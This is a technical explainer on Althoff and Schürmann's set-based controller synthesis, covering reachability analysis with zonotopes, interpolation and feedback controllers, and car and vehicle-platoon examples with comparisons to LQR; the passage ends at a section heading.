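# Set-based controller synthesis with formal constraint guarantees: the work of Matthias Althoff and Bastian Schürmann

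## The control problem and how reachable sets give a guarantee

Controller synthesis automatically computes a control law, the rule that converts a machine's measured state into steering, braking or motor commands. Set-based controller synthesis works with whole sets of states, whereas older methods plan a single path. It produces a controller and a proof that the machine will stay within its limits from every starting state in a given set and under every disturbance in a given range. The proof comes from reachability analysis, a formal verification technique that computes all the states a system can reach.

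Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed one line of such methods, with Bastian Schürmann as lead author. Three controllers appeared in conference papers in 2017 and a fourth in a journal article in 2021. Schürmann's dissertation, *Using Reachability Analysis in Controller Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), collects all four. Much of the research was part of UnCoVerCPS, a European project on machines whose software acts on the physical world. The project ran from January 2015 to December 2018, according to the *Final Report on Dissemination and Exploitation* by Althoff, Pérez and colleagues. It aimed to unify control and verification, which developers had until then treated separately, according to CORDIS, the EU's register of research projects.

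### Reaching a target in time, within limits

Schürmann's running example is a car that travels at about 20 m/s and must finish a gentle left turn in exactly one second. Its state has four parts: speed v, orientation Ψ, and position p_x, p_y. They change according to

dv/dt = a + w₁, dΨ/dt = b + w₂, dp_x/dt = v cos Ψ, dp_y/dt = v sin Ψ.

The controller sets the acceleration a, within ±9.81 m/s², and the steering input b, within ±0.4 rad/s. It cannot control the disturbances w₁ and w₂, which can be as large as 0.5 m/s² and 0.02 rad/s. The car may start at any speed between 19.8 and 20.2 m/s, any orientation within 0.02 rad of straight ahead, and any position within 0.2 m of the origin in each direction. After one second, it should be close to a speed of 20 m/s, an orientation of 0.2 rad, and a position 19.87 m ahead and 1.99 m to the left.

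The general system is dx/dt = f(x, u, w), with state x, input u and disturbance w. The reach-avoid problem is to find a control law that steers every state of an initial set X₀ to a region around a target at a fixed time t_f. Until then the state must stay in a convex set X and the input in a convex set U. The best such control law gives the smallest set of states at t_f. Schürmann measures the size of this set by the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute deviations in each dimension, because most target regions in practice are boxes.

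The disturbance w may vary freely over time within a known bounded set W, so the designer doesn't need to assume a probability distribution for it. But the controller must cope with the worst case, including a sequence of gusts that is extremely unlikely.

For a single starting state and no disturbance, standard numerical optimization solves such problems quickly. An obvious solution for the car is to hold b at 0.2 rad/s and a at zero, which takes it from the center of the box to the target. A set of starting states is harder because it contains uncountably many states, too many to solve an optimization problem for each. Applying the same planned input to all of them doesn't work either. A car that starts at 20.2 m/s and meets a steady disturbance of 0.5 m/s² ends at 20.7 m/s, so the speed range grows from ±0.2 to ±0.7 m/s. Feedback, a correction that depends on the measured state, has to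 bring the states closer together again without violating the input limits.

### Three ways to arrive at a safe controller

According to Schürmann, most of industry designs a controller and then tests it. Engineers simulate finitely many combinations of starting state and disturbance, and redesign the controller if any simulation fails. But two tested trajectories may pass an obstacle on either side while an untested one between them hits it. More simulations make engineers less likely to miss such a failure but cannot rule it out, and a failed simulation often gives little help with the redesign. In *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) also say that simulation is useful for finding faults but cannot rule them out.

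Designing a controller and then formally verifying it closes that gap, because reachability analysis covers every combination at once. But if verification fails, the engineer has to start over with a new controller and can reuse little of the old one. Even a controller that passes may be far more conservative than the limits require.

Schürmann instead combines design and verification in one optimization, so that information about the reachable set shapes the controller during design. The controller can then operate close to the real limits, without the extra margins that engineers add when they cannot fully trust their tests. The four controllers follow this approach to different degrees. Two of them interpolate between precomputed inputs and compute a reachable set after each time step, while the other two optimize over the reachable set more directly. Some trial and error remains. If the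 computed set violates a state limit, the convex interpolation algorithm has to replan with a stricter version of that limit. But engineers can tell from this failure which limit needs attention, which they often cannot do from a crashed simulation.

### Computing with sets

The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can occupy at t under a given controller, for any initial state in X₀ and any disturbance with values in W. The reachable set over a time interval is the union of these sets for all times in the interval. Checking the limits requires the set over the interval, because a car that is inside its lane at 0.1 and 0.2 seconds may have left it in between. For most systems no algorithm can compute the exact set, so in practice one computes an over-approximation, which is guaranteed to contain the exact set but may be larger.

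The Munich group stores these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a center c and generators g₁, …, g_p, and consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, with every α_i between −1 and 1.

In the plane, two non-parallel generators span a parallelogram, and each further generator sweeps the shape along its own direction. Reachability analysis mainly needs two operations, both of which are easy to perform on zonotopes. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, apply it to the center and each generator. To form the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes (written ⊕, the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other), add the centers and join the two lists of generators. Zonotopes can also be a compact way to represent a set. For example, a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners but only ten generators. A box is a special case of a parallelotope, which is a zonotope in n dimensions with exactly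 n linearly independent generators.

Consider a linear system dx/dt = Ax + w, where the matrix A already includes the feedback and W is centered on zero. The algorithm, which the group's software toolbox CORA implements, divides time into short steps of length Δt:

1. Propagate the initial set. Without disturbance a state x moves to e^(AΔt)x in one step, so the algorithm multiplies the whole set by the matrix e^(AΔt).
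2. Take the convex hull of the initial set and the propagated set, that is, the smallest convex set that contains both. If all trajectories were straight lines, the hull would cover every undisturbed state in between.
3. Enlarge the hull by two further sets, one for everything the disturbance can do within Δt and one for the curvature of the trajectories. The result contains every state the system can occupy during the first interval.
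4. For each later interval, multiply the previous interval's set by e^(AΔt) and add the disturbance set again.

The last step takes little computation because linear systems obey superposition. The effects of the starting state and the disturbance add up, so the algorithm can handle them separately.

The car's speed alone can illustrate the calculation. Let z be the deviation from 20 m/s, and suppose a simple feedback a = −5z, so that dz/dt = −5z + w₁. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, the deviation is multiplied by about 0.607, and the disturbance adds at most 0.039. An initial range of ±0.2 m/s therefore shrinks to ±0.161 after one step and to ±0.101 after ten, whereas it grew to ±0.7 with the planned input alone. The feedback acceleration never exceeds 1 m/s² in magnitude. The set computed for the first interval is an over-approximation. The hull is ±0.2, and the disturbance term widens it to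 ±0.239 even before any allowance for curvature, but no real trajectory leaves ±0.2, because at the edge the feedback toward zero is twice as strong as the largest disturbance. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the excess drops to about 0.005.

Superposition does not hold for nonlinear systems. The full car model is nonlinear because its position depends on v cos Ψ. For such systems, the algorithm linearizes the dynamics in each time step and bounds the linearization error by a set L, so that f(x, u, w) lies in f_lin(x, u, w) ⊕ L for all states concerned, where f_lin is the linearized system. The algorithm can then treat L as an additional uncertainty and apply the same steps as for linear systems.

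The error L and the reachable set each grow as the other grows, so the algorithm must compute both together by iteration. If L becomes too large, the user has to start with a smaller initial set or split the set into pieces. Each step also adds generators to the zonotope, so the algorithm eventually has to replace it with a larger zonotope that has fewer generators.

### Why the check is a proof

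Schürmann and Althoff, in *Convex Interpolation Control with Formal Guarantees for Disturbed and Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, rest their guarantee on two inclusions:

true reachable set ⊆ computed set ⊆ X.

The computed over-approximation contains the true reachable set by construction, and the computer checks that the over-approximation lies inside the constraint set X. Every trajectory of the model stays inside the true reachable set by definition, so no trajectory can leave X. For the same reason, the car ends in the computed final set for any disturbance. Input limits need a corresponding argument for the set of inputs that the controller can produce.

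The guarantee does not depend on how the controller was designed. It holds as long as the reachable set of the finished controller, computed with the full disturbance, passes the check, even if the optimizer stopped at a mediocre solution or ignored the disturbance during planning. The group can therefore use fast heuristics in the design without weakening the proof. However, the method can reject a safe controller, because the computed set may extend outside X even when the true set lies inside it. The guarantee also covers a real car only if the model and W capture its behavior.

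The right-hand inclusion needs a test that a computer can carry out quickly. Let the state limits be linear inequalities Cx ≤ d, one per row of the matrix C. Schürmann proves that a zonotope with center c and generators g_i satisfies them if

Cc + Σ|Cg_i| ≤ d,

where the absolute values and the comparison apply row by row. The reason is short. A point of the zonotope has the value Cc + Σα_i Cg_i, and since each α_i lies between −1 and 1, no term can contribute more than |Cg_i|.

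For example, the zonotope with center (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is a parallelogram. For the limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.1, the single row of C is (1, 1). The center contributes 0, the generator (1, 0) contributes 1, and the generator (0.5, 0.5) contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The total is 2, which is below 2.1, so the whole parallelogram respects the limit. The test itself is not conservative, because the corner (1.5, 0.5) reaches the value 2 exactly. If the limit were 1.9, the test would fail and the parallelogram would cross the limit.

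This formula improved on the group's earlier method for general linear inequalities. *Optimal Control of Sets of Solutions to Formally Guarantee Constraints*, by Schürmann and Althoff, had an equivalent test for box-shaped limits, but for general linear inequalities it proposed checking all 2^p candidate corners of the zonotope. With 20 generators, that means checking more than a million points, while the later formula needs 20 terms per inequality.

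### Chaining maneuvers

Reachable sets take too long to compute while a car is driving in traffic, so the group computes short maneuvers in advance. Each of these motion primitives comes with its controller, its initial and final sets, and its reachable set. A maneuver automaton stores them as a graph whose links show which maneuver can safely follow which. On the road, the planner only searches this graph for a sequence whose stored reachable sets stay clear of the predicted positions of other vehicles. The offline problem can therefore use convex limits, such as a top speed, because the nonconvex constraints come mostly from other road users, whose positions are unknown until the car is driving.

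Two maneuvers can be safely linked if the final set of the first lies inside the initial set of the second. Otherwise the car could end the first maneuver in a state for which the second controller offers no guarantee. Schürmann and Althoff's *Optimizing Sets of Solutions for Controlling Constrained Nonlinear Systems* reverses this condition in its introduction, where the initial set must lie inside the preceding final set, but states it correctly in a figure caption. The dissertation has the same error in its introduction and the correct condition in its formal definition.

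The car's dynamics do not depend on its position or heading, so the planner can shift and rotate the second maneuver's initial set before checking whether the first maneuver's final set fits inside it. The dynamics do depend on speed, so the final speeds must fit into the next initial range without a shift. With the planned input alone, the final range of ±0.7 m/s does not fit into an initial range of ±0.2 m/s, so the second maneuver cannot follow the first. The simple speed feedback above reduces the final range to ±0.101 m/s, which would satisfy the speed condition.

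In Schürmann's example, three maneuvers (left, right and straight on) all start from the same initial box. If a maneuver's final set fits inside this box, the car can continue with any of the three. A larger initial box would also accept more final sets, but the controller would then have to correct larger deviations in the same one second, with the same brakes and steering.

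## Controllers that interpolate between precomputed inputs

Two of the 2017 controllers solve the optimization problem for only a few representative points in the set of starting states and combine those solutions for all the others. The convex interpolation controller uses the corners of the set, and the generator interpolation controller uses its center and generators.

### Weighting the corners

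Let the initial set be a polytope, a flat-sided convex shape, with corners x̂₁, …, x̂_q. Every state x in it is a weighted average of the corners,

x = λ₁x̂₁ + … + λ_q x̂_q,

where the weights λ_i are nonnegative and add up to 1. Schürmann and Althoff first compute for each corner an input sequence û_i(t) that brings this corner as close as possible to the target within the limits. For any other state, the controller applies the same weights to these inputs:

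u(t) = λ₁û₁(t) + … + λ_q û_q(t).

For the car's speed alone, without disturbance, z is again the deviation from 20 m/s, so dz/dt = a. Accelerations of −0.2 and 0.2 m/s² bring the corners z = 0.2 and z = −0.2, respectively, to zero in one second. The state z = 0.1 has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on these corners, so the controller applies 0.75·(−0.2) + 0.25·0.2 = −0.1 m/s², which also brings this state to zero in one second.

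For undisturbed linear systems this always works, because of superposition. Write ξ(x, u, t) for the state that the system reaches at time t from x under the input u. Then

ξ(Σλ_i x̂_i, Σλ_i û_i, t) = Σλ_i ξ(x̂_i, û_i, t).

At every moment, the trajectory from x is the same weighted average of the corner trajectories, so it ends in the convex hull of their end points. If the corner trajectories stay in the convex set X and the corner inputs in the convex set U, then the trajectory from x and its inputs do too, because a weighted average of points in a convex set lies in that set. A form of model predictive control, which re-optimizes the inputs while the system is running, already used such interpolation for linear systems. Schürmann and Althoff extended it to nonlinear systems with disturbances.

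The equation fails for nonlinear dynamics. If two cars drive for one second at 20 m/s with constant headings of 0.2 and −0.2 rad, both end 20·cos(0.2) ≈ 19.60 m ahead. A car with the average heading of zero ends 20 m ahead, 0.4 m outside the convex hull of those two end points. With headings of ±0.02 rad, as in the initial box, the gap is only 4 mm, but a proof has to account for it. The weights also depend only on the starting state, so the controller would not correct for disturbances such as a gust that pushes the car off its planned path.

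### Repeating the interpolation at each time step

The repair is to interpolate over short time steps and to compute a reachable set after each one:

1. Plan a reference trajectory from the center of the initial set to the target, ignoring disturbances. The optimizer penalizes large inputs here, so that some braking and steering capacity remains for the other states.
2. At the start of each time step, enclose the current reachable set in a parallelotope.
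3. For each corner of the parallelotope, solve a nonlinear program that steers it as close as possible to the next point on the reference trajectory.
4. Compute the reachable set for this time step under the interpolated inputs, with the full nonlinear dynamics and every allowed disturbance. Its final set is the starting set for the next step.

The controller computes new weights from each new measurement, which turns a series of open-loop plans into feedback. The parallelotope is used only to determine the inputs. The reachability computation in step 4 starts from the original zonotope, so the parallelotope's extra volume does not accumulate from step to step. The input limits hold automatically because every corner input lies in U. The state limits still need the check described earlier, because nonlinear effects and disturbances can push a state outside the hull of the corner trajectories.

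Within a time step, the input depends on the last measured state, not the current one. Schürmann accounts for this in the reachability computation by doubling the length of the state vector. One half evolves with the car, and the other holds the last measured state until the next measurement.

Very short planning steps can also make the optimizer choose poor inputs. Schürmann gives the example of a discrete-time system in which the input changes the speed, but the position responds only one step later. To move it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10, the best input over a single step is zero, because any push adds unwanted speed without yet changing the position. Over two steps, inputs of 10 and −10 solve the task exactly. Steering affects a car's sideways position with a similar delay. The algorithm can therefore let the input change several times within one step, or plan over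 several steps and apply only the inputs for the first.

### A formula for the weights

In two or more dimensions, a point inside a parallelotope has many possible sets of weights. A linear program can find one of them, but solving it takes time while the car is driving. It also gives only numerical values, whereas reachability analysis needs an explicit formula for the control law. *Closed-Form Expressions of Convex Combinations*, by Schürmann, El-Guindy and Althoff, provides such formulas.

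For a parallelotope with center c and generator matrix G, the first step is to map the parallelotope onto a cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1:

x′ = ½G⁻¹(x − c) + ½(1, …, 1).

Each corner of the parallelotope becomes a corner of the cube. The weight of a corner is a product with one factor per dimension. The factor for dimension j is x′_j if the corner's coordinate there is 1, and 1 − x′_j if it is 0.

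Consider the square [−1, 1]² and the state (0.4, −0.2). Here c is zero and G is the identity matrix, so x′ = (0.7, 0.4). The four weights are

- corner (1, 1): 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.28
- corner (1, −1): 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42
- corner (−1, 1): 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.12
- corner (−1, −1): 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18

The weights 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18 add up to 1. The first coordinate of the weighted average is 0.28 + 0.42 − 0.12 − 0.18 = 0.4, and the second is 0.28 − 0.42 + 0.12 − 0.18 = −0.2, as required. The weights add up to 1 in any dimension, because adding the products over all corners amounts to multiplying out (x′₁ + 1 − x′₁)·…·(x′_n + 1 − x′_n), where each factor equals 1. The weights 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.3 also give the state (0.4, −0.2), but the formula always gives the same weights for a given state.

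In Schürmann's timings, the formula took 0.12 ms to compute all the weights for a ten-dimensional parallelotope, while a linear programming solver took 30 ms. In 15 dimensions, the formula took 3.6 ms and the solver took 667 ms. Although faster, the formula still has to compute one weight per corner.

### Why the car experiment used a linear approximation

The weight of the corner (1, 1) is x′₁x′₂, so the control law multiplies state variables together. This makes the controlled system more nonlinear than the car alone, which increases the linearization errors in the reachability analysis and makes the computation take longer. Schürmann and Althoff therefore replaced the exact interpolation with a linear fit in their car experiment.

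Let β(x) = G⁻¹(x − c) be the coordinates of a state in the parallelotope, each between −1 and 1. The approximate control law is

u(x) = c_U + G_U β(x).

An optimizer chooses c_U and G_U to bring the inputs at the corners as close as possible to the optimal ones while keeping every fitted corner input in U. Without this constraint, a fitted input can fall outside U. Suppose the optimal steering inputs at the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the square are −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.4 rad/s. An unrestricted least-squares fit gives u = −0.05 − 0.25β₁ − 0.15β₂. At the state (0.4, −0.2), the fit hardly changes the input, which is −0.120 instead of −0.124. But at the corner (1, 1) it gives −0.45 rad/s, which exceeds the car's limit of 0.4.

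The approximation reduces performance somewhat but does not weaken the guarantee, because the algorithm computes the reachable set with the fitted control law. The published car results also use the fitted law, so they do not show how well the exact interpolation would perform.

### From corners to generators

The number of corners doubles with each additional state variable. To avoid this growth, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Guaranteeing Constraints of Disturbed Nonlinear Systems Using Set-Based Optimal Control*, compute one input sequence for the center of the set and one for each generator. A state x = c + Σβ_i g_i then receives the input

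u(x, t) = u(c, t) + Σβ_i u(g_i, t).

The method starts from a linear system in discrete time, x(t_{k+1}) = Ax(t_k) + Bu(t_k). After N steps without input, the center has moved to A^N c and each generator to A^N g_i. The inputs should steer the center to the target x_f and shrink every generator to zero, so that the whole set ends at the target.

Suppose the set of allowed inputs is a zonotope centered on zero with generator matrix G_U. A vector α with entries between −1 and 1 describes an input sequence as a fraction of the available range, and a matrix R = [A^(N−1)BG_U, …, BG_U] converts it into its effect on the final state. The optimizer minimizes

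‖A^N c + Rα(c) − x_f‖₁ + Σ‖A^N g_i + Rα(g_i)‖₁

subject to

|α(c)| + Σ|α(g_i)| ≤ 1,

where the inequality applies separately to each input at each time.

The inequality couples the sequences because the car applies their sum. In a corner of the set, every β_i is 1 or −1, and all the contributions can have the same sign. In the left turn, for example, the center needs a steering input of about 0.2 rad/s, half of the allowed 0.4, which leaves the other half for the four generators combined. If each generator could use the full range independently, the total could reach 0.2 + 4·0.4 = 1.8 rad/s.

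The cost function is an upper bound on the largest deviation from the target, by the triangle inequality, but the bound can be loose. A set centered on the target with generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) has corners at a distance of 2 in the 1-norm, but its cost is 4. Schürmann and Althoff justify the 1-norm partly by claiming that the bound fails for the 2-norm, the ordinary Euclidean distance. This is a mistake, because the triangle inequality holds for every norm. The actual advantage of the 1-norm is that absolute values can be turned into linear constraints, so the whole problem becomes one linear program. A solver reliably finds the program's global optimum, which minimizes the bound but not necessarily the size of the final set.

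For the nonlinear car, the method again follows a reference trajectory and repeats the optimization in short intervals. It linearizes the dynamics along the reference, encloses the current set in a parallelotope and solves the linear program. Then it computes the reachable set with the original dynamics and all disturbances. The center keeps the inputs of the reference trajectory, so the linear program only has to find inputs for the generators, but the combined inputs must stay within the input limit.

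A parallelotope has one generator per state variable, but each added variable doubles its number of corners, from 16 with four variables to 1,024 with ten and 1,048,576 with 20. Over ten time steps, a system with 20 state variables would require more than ten million nonlinear programs for the corners, compared with ten linear programs for the generators.

The generator method is less suited to strongly nonlinear systems because it uses a linearized model and always gives a linear control law, whereas corner optimization uses the real dynamics. Kochdumper, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *AROC*, a paper on the group's controller synthesis toolbox, recommend convex interpolation for strongly nonlinear systems and the generator method for high-dimensional ones. They also show that the corner method is still usable in eight dimensions. For a platoon of four vehicles, with 256 corners per time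 step, it produced a final set that fit inside the initial set after shifting. *AROC 2026 Manual* (Kochdumper, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) still lists both among the toolbox's six methods for precomputed maneuvers.

### The car experiment

Both 2017 papers test their controller on the car from the previous section, with the same initial box, disturbance bounds and three one-second maneuvers. Each controller measures the state ten times per maneuver and applies four successive input values after each measurement.

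For both controllers, the final sets of all three maneuvers fit inside the initial box after the permitted shift, so the car can chain the maneuvers in any order. Computing a maneuver took about 10 seconds on a dual-core 3.1 GHz computer without parallel processing. While the car drives, the controller only multiplies stored matrices by vectors, which took about 0.01 ms.

Four state variables are too few for the generator method to save time. The convex controller solves 160 small nonlinear programs per maneuver (16 corners in ten steps), while the generator controller solves ten linear programs. Schürmann reports that optimizing the inputs took about 38% of the computing time for the convex controller and 37% for the generator controller, and that reachability analysis took 42% and 43%. The experiment shows that both methods work on a small system, but it cannot confirm the predicted advantage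 in higher dimensions.

The convex interpolation paper by Schürmann and Althoff won the Best Repeatability Award at its conference, a prize for computational results that others can reproduce. The results come from computations with a model of a car, not from tests on a real one.

### The comparison with LQR

Both papers use a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) as a baseline. LQR is a standard feedback design that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. The engineer chooses the weights to balance accuracy against control effort. LQR cannot represent a hard limit such as a maximum steering rate.

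In the convex interpolation paper, Schürmann and Althoff tested an LQR controller with the same reference trajectory and state weights as their own controller. The LQR controller's final sets extended beyond the initial box, so the maneuvers could not be linked. It also required steering rates of up to 0.54 rad/s, above the limit of 0.4 rad/s. With lower input weights, the final sets fit in the box, but the steering rate exceeded the limit by more. With input weights four times as high, the steering rate peaked at 0.40 rad/s, just within the limit, but the final sets became very large.

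The generator paper reports the same conflict with a peak of 1.53 rad/s, almost four times the limit. The LQR controller in that comparison used the generator controller's state weights, which are much heavier than those in the convex interpolation paper and make it react more aggressively. The larger peak therefore does not mean that the generator method beats LQR by a wider margin.

The comparison shows that the task is not trivial, because a common design fails at it, and making that controller gentler or more aggressive fixes one problem but worsens the other. However, a method that accounts for input limits would be expected to beat one that ignores them. The reported tuning was also limited. For instance, the fourfold increase penalized acceleration as much as steering, although the steering limit was the one at risk of being violated. An LQR controller with separate weights for the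 two inputs, or with weights that change during the maneuver, might have done better. Neither paper tests another constraint-handling method on the same car, so the experiments don't show whether interpolation is the best way to respect the limits.

### Late correction of disturbances

Both controllers are open-loop between measurements. They choose the inputs for the next 0.1 seconds from a single measured state, so they cannot respond to a gust that begins just afterwards until the next measurement. In that time, the largest disturbance changes the speed by 0.05 m/s, a quarter of the permitted 0.2 m/s deviation. The reachable set includes this error, so the guarantee still holds, but the final set is larger than it would be with immediate correction.

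The last interval matters most because no later measurement can correct what happens in it. If the disturbances were four times as large, the speed could change by 0.2 m/s in the last 0.1 seconds. This would use up the entire permitted deviation even if the controller had corrected every earlier error. In a later test with such disturbances, Schürmann found that the generator controller's final set no longer fit into the initial box. More frequent measurements would reduce the delay, but each additional update requires another round of optimization when the maneuver is computed.

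## Controllers optimized over the reachable set

A continuous feedback law uses the current state at every moment, so it starts to counter a gust as soon as the gust has any effect. But its strength is hard to choose, because a strong correction limits the effect of disturbances but may require more steering or braking than the machine can deliver. The other two controllers in Schürmann's dissertation leave this choice to an optimizer that computes the reachable set for each candidate control law.

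### Reachability analysis inside the optimizer

Schürmann and Althoff presented the continuous feedback controller in 2017 for linear systems. It has the form

u(t) = u_ref(t) + K(t)(x(t) − x_ref(t)).

Here x_ref is a reference trajectory starting at the center of the initial set, and u_ref is the input that produces it without disturbances. The gain matrix K(t) converts any deviation from the reference into a correction. Both u_ref and K stay constant within each of N time steps.

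A nonlinear program searches for good values of u_ref and K. For each candidate, the solver performs three calculations:

1. Insert the candidate control law into the dynamics and compute the reachable set up to t_f, with every allowed disturbance.
2. Compute the cost from the final set.
3. Check the state limits against the reachable set of each short time interval, and the input limits against all the inputs that the control law can produce in that interval.

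The solver then adjusts the values and repeats the calculations until it finds no further improvement or reaches its iteration limit.

The cost is half the sum of the side lengths of the final set's bounding box, plus the distance of the set's center from the target in the 1-norm. For a final zonotope with center c and generators g_j, this is

Σ_i |c_i − x_f,i| + Σ_i Σ_j |g_j,i|,

where i runs over the dimensions. The cost equals the sum of the largest deviations from the target in each dimension. For example, if the final speeds range from 19.9 to 20.3 m/s and the target is 20 m/s, the center contributes 0.1 and the half-width 0.2. Their sum, 0.3, is the largest deviation in speed. The solver can lower the cost by moving the set toward the target or by shrinking it.

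The input check uses the difference between x and x_ref, and both change during an interval. In 0.01 seconds, a car at 20 m/s and its reference each travel 0.2 m. If the algorithm treated the two positions as independent, it would allow for up to 0.2 m of deviation that cannot occur and would overestimate the inputs. Schürmann therefore adds the reference to the state vector and computes one zonotope for both. The same factors α_i then apply to the car and its reference, so their common motion cancels in the difference.

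A full matrix K has nm entries for n states and m inputs. To reduce the number of search variables, the dissertation instead optimizes the weights of an LQR design, which determine K. With one weight per state and one per input, there are n + m weights. One can be set to 1, because multiplying all weights by the same factor does not change K. The solver therefore has N(n + m − 1) feedback variables, in addition to the Nm reference inputs.

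Since the constraint check uses over-approximations, any feasible result is already verified, even if the solver stops early. But the solver may stop at a local optimum, and no bound exists on the number of iterations it needs. The computation needed for a single reachable set grows with the cube of the number of states.

### Raising the gain as the set shrinks

A small constructed example shows why K should change over time. Let a single state follow

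x⁺ = x + u + w,

where x⁺ is the state after one step, |w| ≤ 0.1 and |u| ≤ 0.5. The state starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and the controller applies u = −kx. If the current set has half-width r, the next one has half-width (1 − k)r + 0.1 for any k between 0 and 1, and the controller needs inputs of up to kr. At the start r is 1, so the input limit allows k to be at most 0.5.

| Step | Fixed k | Half-width | k chosen from the current set | Half-width |
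|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |

After the first step the state is at most 0.6 from zero, so the input limit allows a gain of up to 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. After the second step it allows a gain of up to 2.5, but 1 is best because it cancels the known deviation exactly. With the fixed gain, the half-width can never fall below 0.2, since 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.

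No gain can bring the half-width below 0.1, because the last disturbance acts after the controller has computed its last input. Continuous feedback does not have this delay. If dx/dt = −kx + w, the disturbance can hold the state no farther from zero than the largest |w| divided by k, so a higher gain always helps in principle. In practice, the gain is limited because k times the initial deviation must stay within the input limit, and because the controller also multiplies measurement errors by k.

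### Four vehicles in a platoon

Schürmann and Althoff tested the continuous feedback controller on a platoon of four vehicles that drive close behind one another under central control. The model's eight states are the position and speed of the first vehicle and the three gaps and relative speeds between successive vehicles. Each vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 10 m/s², and disturbances of up to 1 m/s² act on each. The gaps, measured beyond a minimum safe distance, start between 0.8 and 1.2 m and must never fall to zero. Within one second, the platoon must speed up from about 20 to 22 m/s and bring all three gaps close to 1 m.

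With five time steps, the computation took about five minutes. The solver stopped at its iteration limit with a feasible controller. Once shifted by the target state, the final set fit inside the initial box in all eight dimensions. The shift includes 2 m/s of speed, which is permissible here because acceleration in the platoon model does not depend on speed, but would not be for the car model.

For comparison, Schürmann and Althoff tuned LQR controllers by hand, with equal weights on all states and an input weight of 1. With a state weight of 1, the controller respected the input limits but violated the state limits. A weight of 90 satisfied both limits, but the final set extended beyond the initial box. At 700, the final set just fit, but the controller needed more than twice the allowed inputs. They also tried weighting positions and speeds differently, but none of their tunings both respected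 the input limits and kept the final set inside the box.

These LQR controllers had the same weights throughout the maneuver, like the fixed k in the constructed example. An engineer could change the weights over time, but would then have to choose 55 of them for five time steps. The experiment therefore shows the value of automating this choice, but not that LQR feedback is unsuitable, since the dissertation's version of the new controller is also a sequence of LQR gains.

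The method's main drawback was computing time. Schürmann reports that reachability analysis took 78% of the five minutes, although the platoon is linear and its reachable sets require comparatively little computation. In 2017 Schürmann and Althoff considered the approach too slow for nonlinear systems.

### A planned path for each initial state

The combined controller, which Schürmann and Althoff published in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2021, reduces this work by giving the feedback a smaller task. Its control law is

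u(t) = u_ff(x(0), t) + K(t)(x(t) − x_ff(t)).

The planned input u_ff depends on the initial state x(0), and x_ff is the path this input would produce without disturbances. Each initial state thus has its own path toward the target. The state starts exactly on its path, so the feedback input is initially zero and afterward only has to correct disturbances and linearization errors.

In the constructed example, let the planned inputs be −0.5x(0), −0.4x(0) and −0.1x(0). They add up to −x(0), so every initial state would reach zero in three steps without disturbances. The feedback can use k = 1 at every step, because the deviation from the planned path is never more than 0.1. The total input peaks at 0.5, and this constant gain gives the same half-widths as the changing gain did, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Without planned paths, a gain of 1 would require an initial input of 1, twice the limit.

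The algorithm computes the controller in stages:

1. Plan a reference trajectory from the center of the initial set to the target, using the nonlinear dynamics.
2. Linearize the dynamics along this trajectory. Then solve one linear program for the inputs of the generators, as in generator interpolation but for the whole maneuver at once.
3. Optimize one set of LQR weights over the reachable set of the complete controller.

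The last stage uses one set of weights for the whole maneuver, so it has n + m − 1 variables instead of N(n + m − 1), or 11 instead of 55 for the platoon. For a nonlinear system, the gain K can still change over time, because the algorithm recomputes it from the same weights when the linearized dynamics change.

The early stages must leave some input capacity for the later ones. A classical design reserves a fixed share for the feedback, which cannot use any capacity the planned path leaves over. Schürmann and Althoff limit only what the early stages may use and give the later stages whatever remains. Suppose the planned steering for the car may use up to 0.3 of the available 0.4 rad/s but needs only 0.2. A fixed allocation would give the feedback 0.1 rad/s, whereas the combined controller gives it 0.2 rad/s.

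The user still has to choose the limits for the early stages. Gaßmann (2024), in *Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems*, a later dissertation from the same group, identifies this as a weakness of the method and adds that using a single set of weights may reduce performance. Gaßmann instead optimizes the planned inputs and the feedback together, so the user no longer has to choose these limits. In Gaßmann's tests on a spacecraft rendezvous, a car and a water tank system, the joint optimization gave better control performance than the earlier method.

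### Simplified sets and the final check

The solver computes a reachable set for every candidate controller, but almost all candidates are only intermediate steps. Schürmann and Althoff therefore speed up the search by using simplified sets that are not over-approximations. In some calculations, they also replace the nonlinear dynamics with linearized, discrete-time dynamics. After the search, they use the full dynamics to compute an over-approximation of the chosen controller's reachable set and check it against the limits.

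Only this final check provides the guarantee. A simplified set can lie within the limits even when some real trajectories leave them. For example, a linearized model neglects part of the change in a car's forward speed when its heading deviates from the reference. At 20 m/s and a deviation of 0.1 rad, the neglected part is about ½ · 20 · 0.1² = 0.1 m/s. Over one second, this adds up to an error of 0.1 m, half the position deviation that the initial box allows. A solver using the linearized model could therefore accept a controller that fails the final check. The user would then have to repeat the design, for instance with stricter limits in the early stages.

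The pseudocode in the 2021 article stores the controller once all optimization problems are feasible, without a separate final check. The need for an over-approximation at the end appears only in a remark in the text. Anyone who implemented the pseudocode with simplified sets and missed this remark would get a controller without formal guarantees. The dissertation describes storing the reachable set from the last optimization, which is sound only if that set is already an over-approximation.

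The reachable-set computation also has to keep track of which planned path belongs to which state, because two cars can be in the same state at the same time but receive different inputs if they started from different states. Schürmann therefore extends the state vector with the reference trajectory, the planned deviation from it, and the coordinates of the starting state within the initial set. If the initial set is a box, this makes the vector four times as long, with 32 entries for the platoon. While the car is driving, the controller only needs stored trajectories and a few matrix and vector multiplications.

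### The platoon and a car with stronger disturbances

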